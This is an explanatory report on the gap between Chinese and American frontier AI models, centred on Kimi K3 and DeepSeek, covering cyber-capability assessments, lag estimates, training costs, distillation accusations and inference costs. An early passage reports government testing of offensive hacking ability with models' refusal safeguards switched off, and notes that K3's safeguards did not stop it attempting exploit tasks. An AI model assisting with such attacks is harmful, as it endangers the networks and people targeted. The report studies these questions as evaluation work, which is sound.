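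A week after K3's launch, the British and American institutes jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven.

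K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks, and the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the benchmark's highest level on any task, while the leading American models reached it on 20. K3 had therefore closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on the network, but only about a seventh on ExploitBench.

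The institutes called these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the American models refuse many such requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The results therefore fairly compare what each country's developers can build, but overstate the difference between what an ordinary user could get from K3 and from the American models.

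### Had China caught up?

The day after K3's launch, Axios wrote that America's commanding lead "is gone". Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute made the same case in the report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quoted him as writing that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

The description of K3 as "weeks" behind was literally correct on the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap was five to seven weeks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had higher-scoring models, so K3 was ahead of everything from Google and Meta, which have far more chips than Moonshot. Coding and agent tasks are also a large part of what companies pay for.

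Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, agreed that K3 was "a true frontier model", and wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead. But he put the lag at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Mowshowitz thought the lag was at least four months and most likely six. He objected that Axios had declared the lead gone based on Arena's rankings, and expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks.

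Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes judged K3 by other means. Dean Ball of OpenAI found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would make it three and a half to six and a half months behind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Its later training was closer to the frontier, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to distillation.

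The disagreement is mostly over what "caught up" should mean. Fedasiuk was close to right if it means doing the most popular kinds of paid work nearly as well as the best model on sale. But the title of his report better fits matching the frontier in every area, and by that standard he was wrong by several months, because K3 was clearly behind in mathematics and cyber. Estimates from the ECI, Lambert, Mowshowitz and Ball all put that gap at roughly three to six months. They exclude anything American companies had built but not released.

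### Governments as testers

As an American agency, CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese companies. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the export controls on chips. Its officials might like to find that Chinese models are well behind, since that would suggest the controls are working. They might equally like to find a threat, which would justify more controls and a larger budget.

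CAISI's published methods partly address this objection. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It gave all models comparable token budgets and the same software for agent tasks. It checked that it was running V4 properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also published findings favorable to DeepSeek, including that V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

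None of this rules out a biased choice of benchmarks. Outsiders also can't check the held-out tests, because the questions must stay secret for the tests to be useful. CAISI had promised a full description of PortBench but had not published one when it reported V4's score.

The best reason to believe the eight-month estimate is that groups outside government found similar lags. On the ECI, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, released 7.8 months after GPT-5, scored within a point of it. The first Chinese models to score higher than GPT-5, Qwen 3.6 Max and Kimi K2.6, appeared in April 2026, 8.4 months after it. The private benchmarks, most of them unconnected to any government, showed open-weight models eight to ten months behind that spring. The British institute, which has its own reasons to warn about dangerous models, reported a shorter lag than CAISI and said its setup probably underestimated the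 open-weight models slightly. If both institutes distorted their results for political reasons, they did so in different directions.

### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, Associated Press, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These two figures contrast much as 2.7 per cent and eight months did in April, except that Ahmed's is a warning about the future.

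The December results for Kimi K3.1 Pro were just as mixed. It matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, the kind of test on which K3 had been far behind in July, but the newest American models led it by about 17 per cent on the Artificial Analysis index.

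## What a release leaves hidden

Testing a released model shows what it can do, but not how its developer built it or what else the developer has. The best-known misunderstanding of this kind is about how much DeepSeek paid to train R1.

### DeepSeek's training costs

The figure of under $6 million is the cost of the final training of V3, R1's base model. DeepSeek multiplied the chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

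2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The rent is notional because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3 an hour for the same kind of chip, which would put V3's training cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took another 41,000, and preparing examples for it took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to $5.87 million, though headlines such as The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* gave the impression that $294,000 was the whole cost.

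Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 plausible, though some people suspected the company of lying about them. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, DeepSeek's chips had to run at about 23 per cent of their peak speed, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had reported a quarter of the hours, the chips would have had to run at over 90 per cent of peak.

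This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count. Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text its developer trained it on. Twice as much text would have nearly doubled the cost without changing the size of the released files.

More importantly, the sum leaves out salaries, data collection and the cost of running the model for users. It also excludes earlier research and experiments, which DeepSeek stated openly, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledged in a correction. The $294,000 figure for R1 doesn't cover DeepSeek's earlier trials of its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

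Estimates of DeepSeek's wider spending are far higher. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, were confident that the company had spent over $500 million on chips. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost $944 million. They believed the 50,000 Nvidia chips attributed to DeepSeek included only about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Amodei valued 50,000 such chips at around $1 billion, but his figure doesn't independently confirm their estimate, because he took the number of chips from reports based on SemiAnalysis, where Patel works.

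Other companies' accounts suggest how much DeepSeek might have spent on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3 per cent of Zhipu AI's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. If V3 and R1 made up a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, it would have spent between $26 million and $61 million in total. That range is probably too low for 2024 as a whole, since DeepSeek also trained V2 and other models that year.

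| What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 |
| Additional training for R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 |
| Research compute behind the two models | $26–61 million | Other companies' ratios |
| Chips bought over the years | Over $500 million | Patel and colleagues |
| Servers, including chips | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

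These amounts are compatible, because DeepSeek can use the same chips for many models, and it shares them with the hedge fund High-Flyer. But none of the lower figures can be compared with an American company's whole budget. Gregory Allen, a technology-policy researcher, made this point to a US House committee about claims that DeepSeek had done for $5 million what cost American firms hundreds of millions.

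Even on a fair comparison, V3 was cheap to train. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did considerably worse on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Amodei argued that this was normal progress. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, and thought V3 performed like a model trained with about half the compute of the leading American models of a year earlier. V3 should then have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Eight times $5.6 million is $45 million, which fits his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". Amodei runs a competitor, and both factors are guesses, but his argument is a reasonable warning against treating a low training cost as evidence of a breakthrough.

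A missing figure can mislead people too. When DeepSeek released R1 without stating its training cost, Patel and colleagues thought the company was hiding how many chips it had used. At about the same time, Epoch AI estimated that R1's additional training had cost only around $1 million. DeepSeek later published a figure less than a third of that.

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers.

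DeepSeek showed how well this works when it released R1, by training six small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The small models became competent reasoning models. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, while V3's main training text was over 3,000 times as long.

Distillation can therefore raise a company's benchmark scores much faster than its ability to do research, because the company may match a stronger model's scores without learning how to develop such a model itself. This matters when the company wants to go further and has no stronger model to learn from, or if it loses access to the one it was copying. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation,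 according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The accusations and China's reply

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1's release, David Sacks, then at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

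In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That month, OpenAI made similar accusations and Google reported attempts to copy Gemini.

In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The State Department sent a cable, described by TechRadar, telling its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. After K3 came out, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

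On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI. It lists the American models each company had targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

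China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and Beijing also disputed the September advisory, according to the Associated Press (2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with American officials.

Distillation is a standard technique. Kratsios himself has praised "legitimate AI distillation" for producing smaller and cheaper models. Borrowing also goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But the makers of those models had released them for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which China's reply doesn't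 address.

### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges is evidence of a company's effort, but not of how much its model improved. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude. Although MiniMax was accused of the most copying, it produced neither of the two models that surprised people. The remaining exchanges, roughly three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together, would still be enough to matter, given what DeepSeek did with 800,000 examples.

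Copying cannot easily explain R1's reasoning, because OpenAI's o1 showed users only its final answers, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected the steps that led to them. Copying is harder to rule out for the base model. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained V3's base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models without anyone at DeepSeek intending it. For the same reason, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 often introducing itself as Claude is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

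The dates weaken the claim that Moonshot copied Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Older Claude models had been available for much longer, so the dates don't rule out distillation from those.

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena rankings, told The Information that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". K3 had just beaten Fable in Arena's web development ranking. It would be odd for a distilled copy to beat the original, but it could happen if the developer kept only the original's best answers or learned from several models.

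K3's weak results in hacking tests may be evidence that Moonshot copied Claude. The Decoder suggested that K3 did badly because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone copying Claude would get few examples of them. But K3 was also weak at hard mathematics, which Claude does not refuse to do. Moonshot may instead have concentrated on the coding and agent tasks that customers pay for.

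scaling01 looked for a trace of distillation in the pace of progress, and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation is one possible reason. But it is easier to improve when someone else has shown what is possible, and scaling01 looked only at the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories, so the difference may partly be luck.

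Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI is sceptical that copying saves companies much research, because MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

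The best evidence of how much distillation mattered would come from training the same base model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without. Only Moonshot could do this for K3, and it has no reason to publish the result. American companies could help by publishing when each Chinese company used their models and for what kinds of questions. If K3 proved strongest in the subjects Moonshot had asked about most, and Moonshot had asked before the relevant training, the case for distillation would be much stronger. If American companies succeeded in cutting off access and Chinese models fell further behind over the following year, distillation had probably mattered a lot, provided the supply of chips had not changed much at the same time.

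### Unreleased models

Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it. The lag between the best models each side actually has is therefore:

internal lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

A company's release delay is the time between its first internal use of a model and the model's release. If the public lag is five months, and American companies wait six weeks to release a model while Chinese companies wait two weeks, the internal lag is about six months. If Chinese companies waited three months instead, the internal lag would be three and a half months.

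Chinese models will reach the estimated ECI score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 161, around 7 March 2027, according to a projection by scaling01. The lag this implies depends on the starting date used to measure it.

| Starting date | What happened | Months until 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic employees had access to a version | 12.4 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | 11.0 |
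| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5, which scores about 160 | 8.9 |

The last figure is slightly too high because Chinese models should reach 160 a little before 161. The first figure may be wrong if the February version was weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

The change in date has much less effect on K3's backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February raises only the lower end, to 4.7 months, because OpenAI had already released a model close to K3's level by then.

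scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close in July partly because American companies were holding back their best models while the legal rules for releasing them were uncertain. According to this argument, nobody would have spoken of China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both models did come out by October, but scaling01 was only presuming that their training had finished by July. scaling01 also thinks that American companies test their models more thoroughly for safety, which could add about another month to the true lag.

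Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. DeepSeek's V3 report mentioned an internal R1 model, so the company had some version of R1 at least 24 days before releasing it. Outsiders can't put even a minimum on how long Moonshot used K3, the other surprise model, before July. If Chinese delays are as long as American ones, the lag measured from public releases is about right.

### Why steady progress looks sudden

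Release dates can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose the American frontier rises by one point a month and every improvement becomes public immediately. A Chinese developer improves at the same rate, six months behind, but releases a model only once a quarter.

| Date | Frontier | Developer's internal level | Developer's best public model | Apparent lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
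| 1 January, release | 146 | 140 | 140 | 6 |
| 31 March | 149 | 143 | 140 | 9 |
| 1 April, release | 149 | 143 | 143 | 6 |
| 30 June | 152 | 146 | 143 | 9 |
| 1 July, release | 152 | 146 | 146 | 6 |

The apparent lag grows to nine months by the end of each quarter and drops to six overnight. If the developer skipped the April release, the lag would reach 12 months on 30 June and drop back to six the next day. Commentators would probably look for a breakthrough, although nothing unusual had happened in the laboratory.

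Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models improve by 13.8 ECI points a year, or about 3.5 a quarter. K2.6 scored above GPT-5's 150 and K3 scored 157.3, so the jump between them was at most about seven points. Three months of progress at the estimated rate would account for half of that or more.

One way to avoid these swings is to fit a line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 did this for July 2026 and found a lag of 6.1 months. But a fitted line also hides a real acceleration until several more models confirm it.

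### The cost of using a model

A benchmark score usually doesn't show how long a model took to answer or what the answer cost. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga compared K3 with its competitors on response time and cost, measuring cost by the price of running every test in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Output speed, tokens per second | Cost of the full evaluation |
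|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52.0 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | 176.8 | $712 |

K3 was the slowest of the six models. It would take about five minutes to generate 10,000 tokens, compared with a little over two minutes for Fable 5 and under one for GLM-5.2. K3 cost 29 per cent less to evaluate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but 3.4 times as much as GLM-5.2, the best Chinese open-weight model before K3.

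K3 was expensive to evaluate partly because it produced about 130 million tokens of output, while the median model produced about 63 million. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million, the output cost $1,950, or four fifths of the total. With a median amount of output, the evaluation would have cost about $1,430.

K3's speed depends partly on hardware, and Moonshot was so short of hardware that it paused new subscriptions. Another company with better chips could run K3 faster, but K3 would still use just as many tokens to reach an answer.

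Prices are also an unreliable guide to what a model costs its developer to run. R1 sold for less than a twentieth of o1's price, which many people took as proof that it was far more efficient. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to profit margins, which it thought were large at OpenAI and very small at DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to win customers. Neither had seen the companies' accounts, but outsiders can estimate the cost of running an open-weight model by measuring how fast it runs on their own chips.
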